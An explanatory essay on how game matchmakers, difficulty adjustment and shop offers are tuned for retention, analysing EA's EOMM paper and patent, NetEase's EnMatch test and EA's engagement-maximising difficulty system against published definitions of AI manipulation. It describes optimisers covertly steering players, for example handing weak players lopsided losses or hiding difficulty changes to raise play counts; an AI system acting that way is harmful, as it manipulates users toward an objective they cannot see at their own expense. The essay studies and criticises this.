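# Matchmaking, difficulty and offers tuned for engagement in video games, and what they show about manipulation by AI systems

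## How games choose opponents, difficulty and offers

In online video games, software picks a player's opponents. In many games it also sets the difficulty of the next stage and chooses which items the in-game shop offers, when, and at what price. Some of this software is meant to make contests fair, and some is meant to keep people playing or get them to pay. A change that serves one of these aims can work against another. Any system that chooses actions to raise a measured quantity is an optimiser, and that quantity is its objective. A matchmaker tuned to bring players back the next day is an optimiser in the same sense as a chatbot tuned on its users' approval, and games have had such systems for longer.

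### Opponents

Matchmaking is the automatic choice of who plays with or against whom in an online game. It usually starts from a skill rating, a number that the game estimates from past results and that predicts how likely a player is to win. The best-known method comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised it for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. If player A has the rating a and player B the rating b, then

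A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

A draw counts as half a win, so in a game without draws the expected score is A's chance of winning. If A is rated 1700 and B is rated 1500, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is about 0.76, so A should win roughly three games in four. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a 100-point lead for A gives 0.64.

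After each game the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets the size of the change. With K at 32, A gains about 8 points for beating B and drops about 24 for losing. A rating that starts out wrong therefore moves towards the right value as the player finishes more games.

Elo's formula covers two players at a time, but many video games match teams or many individual players against each other. Microsoft Research built TrueSkill for Xbox Live to handle these games too. It stores two numbers for each player, an average skill and the uncertainty around it. The uncertainty starts high, so early results change the estimate a lot, and it shrinks with play. TrueSkill needs about 12 games to place a newcomer in a two-player contest and about 46 in a game of four against four, though the actual number can be three times as high. The matchmaker then looks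 for opponents the player is likely to draw with. Microsoft Research says it prefers even contests because "very few people enjoy playing a match they cannot win or cannot lose."

Ratings predict who will win, but they don't require matches to be even. A company can use them to arrange a 76 or 24 percent chance of winning as easily as a 50 percent chance. Skill-based matchmaking uses the predictions to group players with similar ratings. Engagement-optimised matchmaking, which Electronic Arts has explored, chooses the pairings that minimise total predicted churn, the number of players expected to stop playing.

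### Difficulty

Games played against the computer can adjust their difficulty automatically in response to the player's record, which is called dynamic difficulty adjustment. *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) describes how to build such a system. The developer first chooses variables that reflect success or failure, such as deaths over time. Three to five are usually enough. The developer then sets a reference value for each, ideally from test players who said they had fun. At regular intervals, the system divides the player's performance by the reference. With a margin of 0.2, a result below 0.8 means that the game is too hard, and a result above 1.2 means that it is too easy.

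The system can then change attributes (how much damage an enemy does), behaviours (how predictably a watchtower sweeps its light) or events. For example, it might guarantee that the next enemy drops a healing potion when a struggling player is low on health.

Sepulveda and colleagues also advise developers to hide all this. They recommend making changes while the player's character is dead, or between scenes, because a player who notices the adjustment enjoys the game less. They aim for what psychologists call flow, a state in which a task is neither boring nor frustrating, and they mention better retention and monetisation as commercial benefits. Secrecy in this field therefore began at least partly as ordinary design advice, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of a company's intentions.

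### Offers, and how free games earn money

A game can also set the offers it makes to players. A microtransaction is a small purchase made inside a game, usually for a virtual item or virtual currency. *Unfair play?* (King, Delfabbro and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical price at one to five dollars. It also describes a 2015 disclosure by an anonymous producer of free games, who said their company searched its records for highly active players and made paid items to suit them. For example, the company found players' favourite sports teams on their linked Facebook pages and made items in the team colours.

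Such effort makes sense under the free-to-play model, in which the game is free and a minority of players fund it through their purchases. Playtika is an Israeli company that runs mobile games such as Bingo Blitz and Slotomania. According to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025, in-game purchases brought in 97.7 percent of its $2.76 billion in revenue. On an average day, 4.4 percent of users bought something, and a small subset of those buyers accounted for a large part of the revenue.

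Playtika's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives newer figures, for April to June 2026: 8.0 million users on an average day, of whom 367,000, or 4.6 percent, paid. Revenue came to $1.01 per user per day, which works out at about $22 for each person who paid that day. (The share of users who ever pay must be higher than 4.6 percent, since someone who buys once a month counts on only one day in thirty.)

Players are also expensive to attract. In the first half of 2026, Playtika spent $613 million on sales and marketing, about 42 percent of its revenue. It plans this spending around a payback period, the time new users take to bring in as much as it cost to attract them. A player who leaves before buying anything is a loss, and a regular buyer who leaves is a larger one. Playtika says it delivers offers to players "at optimal points in their game journeys" and has separate strategies for users who have not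 yet paid, those who have, and those who have become inactive.

Game companies often use three measures. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as time spent or matches played. Retention is the share of users who return within a set period. Churn is a user's failure to return within a set period, which may be hours or weeks depending on who measures it. All three are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that a company uses in place of what it or the player cares about. For example, a player who logs in every evening because they enjoy the game adds as much to retention as one who does so for fear of losing a daily bonus.

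To learn whether a change moves one of these numbers, a company runs an A/B test, in which it assigns users at random to two versions of the product and compares the results. Playtika has an in-house system for running these tests. Suppose 100,000 players get the old version and 100,000 get the new one, and 40 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second come back the next day. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of even half a percentage point between groups that large, and because players were assigned at random, the gap can't be due to keener players choosing the new version. The company can therefore attribute the difference to the change. To learn whether players also enjoyed the game more, it would have to ask them.

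Academic researchers use the same design, and one of their results bears on that gap. *Objective Difficulty-Skill Balance Impacts Perceived Balance but Not Behaviour* (2023) reports a preregistered experiment in which 309 people played a game resembling Go against a computer. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three ratios of difficulty to skill. The ratio changed how balanced the game felt but not how people behaved. A single board game cannot settle the matter for products that people play for months, but a company that watched only behaviour would have missed an effect that players could report.

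### When tuning becomes manipulation

Every part of a game influences the player, so influence cannot be the test. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, draw four conditions from earlier work on manipulation:

- Incentive: influencing people in some way increases the reward that the system receives in training. The system may still never act on the incentive, for lack of data or ability.
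- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This excludes accidents, and implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.
- Covertness: the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: on one definition, the person would have been better off on balance if the system had not acted.

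Carroll and colleagues do not claim that these add up to an agreed definition, and each has problems. They think covertness is probably a prerequisite, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) is more cautious, treating covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that backfires in some cases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. This focus on the objective matters in games, where a player may know that a matchmaker exists, and roughly how it works, without knowing what it is for.

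The idea of intent also has to be adapted for games. Carroll and colleagues have in mind systems that learn to manipulate people even though no designer meant them to. They describe one possible check, which is to change how a system's actions affect people and see whether the system changes its behaviour to keep its influence. When a person wrote the rule by hand, the relevant intent is that person's.

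Harm is the hardest of the four conditions to assess, because it requires a comparison, and it is unclear whether players should be compared with how they would fare against random opponents, against equal ones, or without the game that evening. Dropping the condition does not help much, because a program that reorders mathematics exercises to improve learning is also meant to change its users, and could then count as manipulation.

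Some racing games slow the leader or help the drivers behind, a technique designers call rubber banding. Mario Kart, for example, gives better items to drivers at the back. For *The Trick is to Stay Behind?*, Gonçalves, Barros and colleagues (2024) built a two-player race with seven such devices and tested them on eight pairs of friends. The players gave the lowest average fairness score, 2.56, to a forced handbrake, a sudden loss of speed that the leader could not avoid. Clearing obstacles from the path of the player behind scored 4.06.

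The handbrake irritated people but did not manipulate them. The designers added it deliberately, so there was intent, but the incentive condition hardly applies because a fixed rule receives no reward. The effect was not covert, since both players saw and heard it, and one dropped back on purpose to escape the brake, then won. On harm, *Improving Player Balancing in Racing Games* (Cechanowicz, Stavness and colleagues, 2014) found that both novices and experts preferred races with balancing, and that it did not spoil the experts' experience.

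Many commercial racing games hide the rubber band. In Burnout and Need for Speed, according to a game-design book in O'Reilly's online library, it invisibly controls the speed of the computer's cars. Players interviewed by Gonçalves and colleagues disagreed about whether hiding it is acceptable. One wanted the balancing to be too subtle to notice, while another thought hiding it was bad. A hidden rubber band meets two conditions for manipulation, intent and covertness, but it is hard to name anyone who is worse off for a close race with no money on it.

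In September 2019, Epic announced that it would add computer-controlled opponents to its free-to-play shooter Fortnite (Epic Games, 2019). These bots would "behave similarly to normal players", and players would meet fewer of them as their skill improved. Epic's stated purpose was to give people a better path for improving. It also had an evident incentive to keep beginners, who may leave if they lose every match, because it sells items to players who stay. Epic clearly placed the bots on purpose, but the announcement does not show whether it tuned their number for learning or for retention.

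Epic's use of bots was only partly covert. The company told everyone that the bots existed, but GameSpot's *Yes, Fortnite Has Bots Now And No, They Aren't Very Good* reported that it was unclear exactly how and when a player was facing them. Beginners might come away with a false idea of their own ability, or they might just have a more pleasant first week. Epic's internal test results would help show which happened, particularly if they recorded more than whether players came back. The stakes are higher when players enter for money and the operator uses a tailored bot, an entrant whose score the operator sets to give a particular player a chosen result.

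### Grades of evidence

Outsiders learn about these systems from sources that vary widely in how much they can prove. A patent describes a design but cannot establish that any game ever used it. King and colleagues studied patents because these disclose a design's main features and intended purpose, which companies otherwise keep private. They selected 13 of 429 search results and present them as a sample of what the industry is able to do, but do not claim that games in general work this way. Many companies avoid patents to keep their designs secret.

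A simulation shows what would happen if real players behaved like the modelled ones. An A/B test measures an effect on real people, within the limits of what the company recorded and chose to publish. A company's filings are good evidence of what it sells and how it earns money, but weaker evidence that its tools work as well as it tells investors.

Litigation in Washington State over casino-style mobile games, which Playtika describes in its annual report, includes both court findings about companies' conduct and unproven allegations. In September 2024 a court held that two slot-themed games from High Five Games, a Playtika competitor, were illegal gambling under state law, and in February 2025 High Five was ordered to pay $24.9 million. Playtika had settled a similar lawsuit in 2020, which left the truth of the claims undecided. On February 3, 2026, the state's attorney general sued Playtika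 and several other companies over their casino-style games. That suit carries more official weight than a customer's, but its claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

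## Electronic Arts' matchmaking for retention

Electronic Arts (EA) publishes sports series such as Madden NFL and the shooter Apex Legends. In 2017 an EA intern, four EA employees and two academics published a method for engagement-optimised matchmaking, or EOMM. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) argue in *EOMM* that pairing players of equal skill relies on a guess about what they want. A cautious player protecting a rank among friends may dislike an even match that a risk taker would enjoy, and the same player may want a different kind of match after three losses than after three wins.

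They support this with figures from a popular EA game they do not name. The table gives the share of players who stopped playing for seven days after a match, grouped by their last three results, listed from oldest to newest.

| Last three results | Share who stopped |
|---|---|
| Draw-loss-win, loss-loss-win, loss-draw-win, or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Draw-loss-loss, loss-win-loss or loss-draw-loss | 4.6–4.7% |
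| Win-win-loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

The latest result matters most, since every sequence here that ends in a loss carries a higher risk than any that ends in a win. Earlier results matter too, because a win after two losses carries a lower risk than a third win in a row. These are averages over different people, so they do not prove that losing drives players away. Someone who has just lost three times may have been weaker, or less keen on the game, to begin with.

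No matchmaker can let everyone win, but it can influence who does.

### How EOMM pairs players

Chen and colleagues develop their method for one-on-one matches. It first predicts results with Glicko, a rating system like Elo's that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Glicko gives no probability for a draw. About a fifth of the real matches were draws whatever the gap in skill, so they set the probability of a draw at 20 percent for every pair. The ratings determine how the other 80 percent is split between the two players.

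The next step is to predict what each possible result would do to each player. For this they use logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a player by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. The facts are the results, goal differences and timing of the player's last ten matches, how many matches they have played in the last eight hours, day, week and month, and the result of the match about to start. A player counts as churned if they play no further one-on-one match within eight hours. (Someone who goes to bed after a good match has churned.)

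The model assumes that an opponent affects a player's decision to stay only through the result. For the match about to start, a narrow loss therefore counts the same as a thrashing, and a pleasant opponent the same as an abusive one. With that assumption, the cost of pairing player i with player j is

cost(i, j) = Σ P(result) × (i's churn risk after that result + j's churn risk after it)

where the sum runs over a win for i, a win for j and a draw.

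Finally, the matchmaker chooses among all the possible pairings. It treats the waiting players as a graph, in which each player is a point and a line joins every two players. Each line has a weight, which is higher for pairings the matchmaker rates as worse. The matchmaker then looks for the set of lines that gives every player exactly one opponent at the lowest total weight, which mathematicians call a minimum-weight perfect matching. There are 3 ways to pair four players, 945 ways to pair ten and about 3 × 10^78 ways to pair a hundred, which is too many to check. Jack Edmonds published an algorithm in 1965 that finds the best one without checking them all, and in later versions the running time grows at worst with the cube of the number of players.

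EOMM minimises the total risk of leaving across players, so it will raise one player's risk whenever that lowers another's by more. The same method can also be used for other objectives, and Chen and colleagues mention time in the game "or even spending".

### When even matches keep people playing

The paper also asks when skill-based matchmaking would be the right choice. Suppose that a player's churn risk depends only on the result of the next match, and write c(Win), c(Lose) and c(Draw) for the three risks. A draw then costs 2c(Draw) across the two players, and any other result costs c(Win) + c(Lose), whoever wins. All the matchmaker can change is how often players draw. If players of equal skill draw more often than others, two cases follow:

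- When c(Win) + c(Lose) is greater than 2c(Draw), even matches are the best choice for retention.
- When c(Win) + c(Lose) is less than 2c(Draw), even matches are the worst choice.

This condition matters little in the game that Chen and colleagues studied, where the chance of a draw hardly varied with the skill gap. If every match has a 20 percent chance of a draw and churn depends only on the next result, all pairings have the same expected churn. EOMM can then do better than random pairing only where players' histories make them react differently to the same result.

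The seven-day figures show how that works. Leave out draws, take 2.65 percent as the risk after loss-loss-win, and suppose that four players are waiting. Two have lost their last two matches, and two have won their last two. A match between them can then cost the following, in percentage points of churn risk summed over both players:

- Two losing players meet: one recovers and the other loses again, for 2.65 + 5.1 = 7.75.
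- Two winning players meet: 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6.
- A losing player beats a winning player: 2.65 + 4.9 = 7.55.
- A losing player loses to a winning player: 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8.

Pairing players within each group gives a total of 7.75 + 8.6 = 16.35 points. If the matchmaker instead pairs players across the groups, and every match is even, the two matches average 8.175 points each. The total is again 16.35, so the choice of pairing makes no difference when opponents are evenly matched.

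Suppose that each losing player has an 80 percent chance of beating a winning one, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. In each crossed match, the two players' percentage chances of leaving then add up to 0.8 × 7.55 + 0.2 × 8.8 = 7.8, and the total for both matches falls to 15.6. If the losing players are the weaker ones, with a 20 percent chance of winning, the total for crossed matches is 17.1, and EOMM would instead pair the losing players with each other and the winning players with each other. So the gain comes only from uneven matches, and only when the stronger player is the one who has been losing. The gain is also small, since in a thousand such groups of four, 156 players would leave instead of about 164.

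For players who have won two in a row, this pairing lowers the chance of winning from 50 to 20 percent and raises their own churn risk from 4.3 to 4.66 percent. They can see that their opponent is strong, but not why they were matched. If they care about winning, they are worse off than in an even match, but perhaps no worse off than against a random opponent.

### The simulation

Chen and colleagues fitted their models to 36.9 million matches played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016. They then simulated a waiting room. In each round, they drew a pool of 100 to 500 players from real records, paired them, and used the skill model to simulate who won and the churn model to simulate who left. They ran 10,000 rounds for each pool size and compared EOMM with skill-based pairing, random pairing and a reversed EOMM that maximises predicted churn. The table shows the average number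 of players who stayed. The second-to-last column gives EOMM's gain over skill-based pairing, recomputed from those averages.

| Pool | Reversed EOMM | Random | Skill-based | EOMM | Gain, recomputed | Gain as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.50 | 51.81 | 52.52 | 51.90 | −1.2% | none |
| 200 | 103.39 | 103.97 | 103.96 | 104.24 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 154.57 | 156.09 | 156.05 | 157.50 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
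| 400 | 206.65 | 207.09 | 207.43 | 209.37 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 258.21 | 259.65 | 259.24 | 261.19 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The gains stated for pools of 400 and 500 match EOMM's lead over random pairing, not its lead over skill-based pairing. This error matters little, because the average gain over the four larger pools is still 0.7 percent, the figure the paper uses. Leaving out the pool of 100 matters more, because the average gain over all five pools is 0.3 percent. Even the gap between EOMM and its reverse is always below 2 percent, so in this model opponents have only a slight effect on whether people keep playing.

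A more basic problem is that simulated players leave according to the same churn model that EOMM uses to minimise predicted churn. This setup alone should make EOMM retain more players than the other methods.

This also makes the loss at pool size 100 very odd. Chance is not a plausible explanation, although Chen and colleagues suggest that randomness has more effect in small pools and that more rounds might help. If each player has roughly an even chance of staying, the number who stay from a pool of 100 typically varies by about 5 from round to round. An average over 10,000 rounds typically varies by about 0.05, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.07. EOMM fell short by 0.62, roughly nine times as much.

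The results for random pairing have a similar problem. Random pairing should keep the same share of players at any pool size, but it kept 52.0 percent in a pool of 300 and 51.8 percent in a pool of 400, a gap nearly seven times what chance would typically produce. Something else seems to have differed between runs, perhaps the sample of player records, and its effect is about as large as the gains that the paper credits to EOMM.

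The form of the churn model is another limitation. Going by the paper's list of inputs, the regression includes each fact about a player separately, so winning rather than losing changes every player's odds of leaving by the same factor. In the seven-day figures, a win instead of a loss roughly halves the risk of leaving after two losses but cuts it by only a quarter after two wins. The worked example depends on that difference, but the simulated matchmaker's churn model could not represent it. The matchmaker could only steer wins towards players whose chance of leaving was near 50 percent, where the same proportional change in odds changes the probability most.

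Chen and colleagues then extrapolate to people who play 20 matches within eight hours. They compound the 0.7 percent gain 20 times (1.007^20 is about 1.15) and conclude that EOMM would retain 15 percent more of them. But only about 52 percent of the simulated players stay after each round. At that rate, two in a million would remain after 20 rounds. That is three or four of the 1.68 million people in the data, and the 15 percent improvement would add half a person.

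Real players differ, and someone who has played ten matches this evening is probably more likely than average to play an eleventh. But the 0.7 percent increase comes from drawing a new pool of players every round, so it may not apply to them. The total number of matches is a more useful measure. If 52 percent of players stay after each match, they play 2.08 matches on average. Raising that share by 0.7 percent, to 52.4 percent, brings the average to 2.10, a gain of 0.8 percent.

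### The patent, and what EA has said

EA also patented the method. The patent has a priority date of October 21, 2016, about five months before the paper appeared, and the US patent office issued it on May 14, 2019. The first claim, which Patent Arcade reproduces in *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,327*, follows the paper closely. It covers building a graph of waiting users, giving each line between two users a weight that reflects both users' churn risks, selecting lines that cover everyone, and then starting a match. The claim is broader than the paper in that it requires the weights to depend on churn risk only "at least in part", so it would also cover a matchmaker that mixes churn with skill.

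EA received a second patent under the same title, *Multiplayer video game matchmaking system and methods* (Xue, Zaman and colleagues, 2020). All five inventors also co-wrote the EOMM paper. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent No. 10,610,786* summarises a separate EA patent from the same year, which includes predicted retention, skill, play style and time in the queue among its criteria for choosing players.

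EA does not appear to have said publicly whether any of its games has used EOMM. Its best-known denial is about dynamic difficulty adjustment. EA acknowledged owning a patent on that technology but said it "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be," DSOGaming reported. EA added that it would not use such technology to give anyone an advantage or disadvantage in online multiplayer. A matchmaker can change who plays whom without changing the game itself, so a company could truthfully say all this and still match players for retention.

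EA has been more forthcoming about Apex Legends, a free-to-play shooter made by its studio Respawn. *Apex Legends™: Matchmaking Update 2024* (EA, 2024) describes good matchmaking as placing a player in a squad of similar skill, in a lobby of squads within the player's range. EA_Mako posted a question-and-answer session for EA, *Let's talk about Apex Legends Matchmaking*, in which a Respawn developer attributes the wider skill gaps in limited-time modes to fewer players, not looser rules. Both sources describe a skill-based system, though EA could still monitor retention when tuning it.

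According to PC Gamer's *Is Apex Legends making the biggest overhaul of a matchmaking system ever?*, Respawn has also said that matches should gradually get easier for someone on a losing streak because the player's skill rating adjusts. EOMM could produce the same pattern because a win might keep that player from leaving. An easy match after several losses therefore cannot confirm a player's suspicion that the queue is rigged.

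### A live test at NetEase

The best published evidence that matchmaking for engagement works on real players comes from a different company, NetEase of China. *EnMatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the company's AI laboratory, extends the idea to teams, where EOMM's method of finding pairs no longer applies. One neural network predicts whether each player will start another match within 30 minutes, given everyone on both teams. A second network learns by trial and error to choose teams that score well on those predictions, and a search step then swaps players to improve the result.

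Their data also show that winning more doesn't always keep more people playing. In a three-against-three game, players in a main role left after 8.4 percent of three-loss runs, compared with 6.2 percent for players in a support role. After three wins, the main players left 4.9 percent of the time, which was within the range of 4.0 to 5.1 percent for mixtures of wins and losses.

Wang and colleagues then ran a two-week A/B test in two live games, an online basketball game with teams of three and a role-playing game with teams of 15. Two older algorithms, OptMatch and GloMatch, each ran in two versions, one tuned for even matches and one for engagement. Each version received the same share of traffic, and the table shows how many matches players completed in total under each.

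| Algorithm | Basketball, even matches | Basketball, engagement | Role-playing, even matches | Role-playing, engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptMatch | 197,862 | 219,284 (+10.8%) | 50,637 | 54,924 (+8.5%) |
| GloMatch | 195,993 | 214,973 (+9.7%) | 50,795 | 55,133 (+8.5%) |

Only the objective changed within each row, so this is a fairly clean test of the objective's effect. EnMatch itself did better still, with 222,880 matches in the basketball game (13 percent more than the better of the two fair versions) and 59,097 in the other (16 percent more).

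These gains are about ten times as large as any in EOMM's simulation, and they were measured in real players. But Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, and the number of matches played would also rise if lopsided matches ended sooner. They measured how much people played and did not report asking players whether they enjoyed it. Their closest evidence on enjoyment is an earlier, non-randomised comparison of 10,000 teams of similar players with 10,000 mixed teams. Mixed teams that won chatted 19 percent more and gave each other 16 percent more upvotes.

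NetEase has denied using such a system in its shooter Marvel Rivals. When players suspected that it did, the game's lead combat designer replied that "Marvel Rivals does not use EOMM," PCGamesN reported.

### Who loses when a matchmaker maximises play

EOMM looks only one match ahead. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (Mingliu Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) studies how a matchmaker can maximize play over all future matches. (Mingliu Chen is not the Zhengxing Chen of the EOMM paper.) In its simplest model, players are either strong or weak. Strong players always beat weak ones, players of equal strength each win half the time, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits for good.

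The optimal policy creates as many matches as possible between weak players who have just won and strong players who have just lost. The strong player wins and is no longer one loss away from quitting. The weak player loses, but a single loss isn't enough to make them quit, so nobody quits that round.

Suppose 100 strong players have just lost and 100 weak players have just won. Under skill-based matchmaking, half of the strong players lose again and quit, leaving 150 players. If each strong player instead plays a weak one, all 200 stay. But the weak players are then one loss from quitting, and half of them leave when they next play each other.

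The equations in the online appendix to Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei's paper can be used to follow both groups until every player has quit. The table shows how many more rounds each player can expect to play before quitting.

| | Skill-based | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Each strong player | 3 | 9 |
| Each weak player | 5 | 3 |
| All 200 players together | 800 | 1,200 |

Total play rises by 50 percent, the most the policy can achieve in this model from any starting population. All of that gain goes to the strong players. The weak players lose more often and leave sooner than they would with fair matches.

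The appendix also gives the value of each kind of player, measured in rounds of play. When strong players are plentiful, one more weak player who has just won adds 9 rounds to the total. That player stays for only 3 of them. The other 6 come from strong players who stay because they had someone to beat. An operator that watched only the total would think the game was doing well, and would have to break the figures down by skill to notice that the extra play depended on weak players losing.

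When weak players greatly outnumber strong ones, the optimal policy also pairs strong players who have just lost with weak players who have just lost. The weak player in each pair then quits for certain. Pairing players of equal skill would have lost the same number of players in that round, but some of them would have been strong.

The model can also include a paid upgrade that turns weak players into strong ones. If the operator values the revenue, the optimal policy gives weak opponents to strong players who have paid before giving them to equally strong players with the same recent record who have not. Selling upgrades reduces total play when at least half of the players are already strong, because it leaves fewer of the weak players the policy relies on. It can increase total play when nearly everyone is weak.

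As in the worked example for EOMM, the gain depends on uneven matches. The appendix proves that the largest possible gain never grows as a strong player's chance of beating a weak one falls from 100 percent, and that it is zero at 50 percent. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei also address EOMM's 15 percent figure. They note that the EOMM paper conjectured that gains would keep compounding, and they prove that this is impossible. Under any policy, players eventually lose enough games in a row to quit, so the total amount of play is finite.

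To get more realistic numbers, they used a version of the model with more skill levels and less extreme odds, and estimated churn from 5.4 million matches on Lichess, a chess site. The optimal policy then produced 4 to 6 percent more play than skill-based matchmaking. Planning beyond the next match added little. In one variant, policies based only on the next match gained 4.7 or 5.3 percent, depending on how they broke ties, compared with 5.4 percent for the optimal policy. Random pairing did worse than skill-based pairing in every variant in the appendix, whereas the two performed about equally in EOMM's simulation.

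These are still calculations, since nobody on Lichess played under the policy. The 2022 abstract also said that better matchmaking could cut the percentage of bots by 15 percent, but the journal version of *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* says 3 percent.

Lei said in INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing, Study Finds* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, that such policies can extend participation "without sacrificing overall balance." That is hard to reconcile with the two-level model, in which the policy works by matching weak players, after a win, with opponents who are certain to beat them. A matchmaker can also plan ahead with a different objective. Li, Qu and Xu (2026), in *Dynamic Balancing and Matchmaking in Competitive Live-Service Games*, choose matches and adjust the game's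 balance together to bring players' results closer to parity, and they test the method on data from the mobile game Clash Royale.

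## Electronic Arts' difficulty adjustment in level-based games

A company can let everyone win a game against the computer, or almost no one, by changing the difficulty, whereas a matchmaker can only distribute wins among players. Early research on dynamic difficulty adjustment aimed to keep players from getting bored or frustrated. EA later used the technique to maximise how much they played.

### The older aim

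Hamlet, from 2004, is the earliest system listed in Sepulveda and colleagues' survey. *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* describes how Hunicke and Chapman built it into the engine of the shooter Half-Life. Hamlet looks for "flailing", when a player keeps running short of what the next fight requires. It tracks the damage a player takes, models the total over the next stretch of play as a bell curve, and calculates the chance that this total will exceed the player's remaining health. For example, if a player has 45 health points and the next fight takes away 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the chance of running out is about 31 percent.

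When a player is likely to die, Hamlet can leave a health pack nearby or make the enemies less accurate. Hunicke and Chapman planned a gentle policy that would keep players at around half health and a harsher one that would keep experienced players at 15 or 20 percent for most of the game. They had not yet tested either on players. They intended to monitor players' heart rates and call the system a success if players survived longer and stayed equally excited.

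In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), Xue, Wu and three colleagues, all EA employees, objected that earlier difficulty adjustment systems only helped players with their immediate difficulties. A designer might know that a frustrated player needs an easier level, but not how much easier for the best long-term result. They therefore chose a single objective for the whole game, the total number of rounds a player will ever play, under which frustration matters only if it makes the player quit.

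### A graph of levels and attempts

The method applies to games in which a player must win one level to unlock the next. Xue and colleagues describe a player's position by two numbers, the level k and the attempt t. Let w be the chance of winning the current round, cW the chance of quitting after a win, and cL the chance of quitting after a loss. Three things can then happen:

| Outcome | Probability |
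|---|---|
| The player wins and starts the next level | w(1 − cW) |
| The player loses and tries again | (1 − w)(1 − cL) |
| The player quits | w × cW + (1 − w) × cL |

Quitting here means not playing for seven days. If R(k, t) is the number of rounds that a player at level k and attempt t can expect to play from then on, including the current one, then

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − cW) × R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − cL) × R(k, t+1)

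(The paper prints R(k+1, t) in the middle term, but its text and diagram send a winner to the first attempt at the next level.)

Dynamic programming solves this backwards. Finishing the game has a value of zero, since no rounds remain. The program then computes the values for the last level, then the one before it, and so on, so it always has both values on the right-hand side when it needs them. At each step it picks the w that maximizes R within the range the level allows. To keep the graph small, Xue and colleagues stop at 30 attempts per level and give that state a value of 1.

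R changes linearly with w, so the best value of w is almost always at one end of its range. If (1 − cW) × R(k+1, 1) is larger than (1 − cL) × R(k, t+1), a win leads to more play than a loss does, so the program makes the round as easy as it can, and if it is smaller, as hard as it can.

This model does not account for flow, the designers' term for a balance between boredom and frustration. It assumes that the chances of quitting after a win or a loss do not depend on how hard the round was, so a hopeless defeat and a near miss on the same attempt are equally likely to make a player quit. Guo, Thawonmas and Ren (2024), in *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, criticise the field for the opposite extreme, an "unhealthy reliance" on flow theory.

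### A two-level example

Suppose a game has two levels and the company can set the chance of winning anywhere from 15 to 75 percent. After a win, 5 percent of players quit. After a first loss at a level, 10 percent quit, and after a second, 40 percent. Anyone who returns after two losses plays one last round and stops. The table works backwards from the end. Its second and third columns give the expected number of further rounds after a win and after a loss, allowing for players who quit.

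| Position | After a win | After a loss | Best choice | Expected rounds, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, second attempt | 0 | 0.60 | Hard | 1.51 |
| Level 2, first attempt | 0 | 1.36 | Hard | 2.16 |
| Level 1, second attempt | 2.05 | 0.60 | Easy | 2.69 |
| Level 1, first attempt | 2.05 | 2.42 | Hard | 3.36 |

The program makes players likely to lose their first round, because most of them will try again. It then makes them likely to win the second, because another loss would drive many of them away. On the last level it makes every round hard, because winning ends the game.

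A player can expect to play 3.36 rounds under this policy, compared with 2.36 if every round is as easy as possible and 2.70 if every round is as hard as possible. But the chance of beating both levels within two attempts each is 18 percent, compared with 80 percent in the easy game. Switching from the easy game to this policy would raise measured engagement by 42 percent and leave people who play to finish much worse off.

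The result depends on how little of the game is left. If reaching level 2 were worth more than about 3.4 rounds, the program would make the first attempt at level 1 easy too. EA tested its system on a game with more than 200 levels, where helping most players advance would probably add more rounds than holding them back. Still, Xue and colleagues chose to count rounds partly because this stops the program from rushing players to the end.

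### EA's live tests

The game was a mobile match-three puzzle, in which players swap neighbouring pieces to line up three of the same colour. Each round started from one of 100 boards. On one level, players won 75 percent of rounds on the easiest board and 15 percent on the hardest, so the hardest took about five times as many attempts to win. EA's system could therefore set the difficulty by choosing the board. It picked at random from five suitable boards so players would not keep getting the same one.

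Xue and colleagues wanted a method that players could not see, so they adjusted difficulty by choosing the board, which players already expect to vary. If they had lowered the score needed to pass a level, someone retrying the level would have noticed and felt less proud of winning.

The system used only the level and the attempt number to estimate a player's chance of quitting, so everyone on their fifth attempt at level 40 got the same difficulty target, whatever their skill or past spending. Each estimate also came only from players who had reached that attempt, and people who try a level ten times are presumably more patient than those who give up after two.

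The A/B test began two weeks after the game's worldwide release. The control group still got random boards. EA raised the share of players in the treatment group in three phases. The first two lasted about a month each, and the third had run for about four months when the paper appeared.

| Phase | Share treated | Rounds, iOS | Rounds, Android | Time, iOS | Time, Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
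| 1 | 10% | +4.4% | +4.5% | +4.4% | +4.8% |
| 2 | 40% | +7.0% | +7.9% | +7.9% | +9.0% |
| 3 | 70% | +7.2% | +6.3% | +8.0% | +7.3% |

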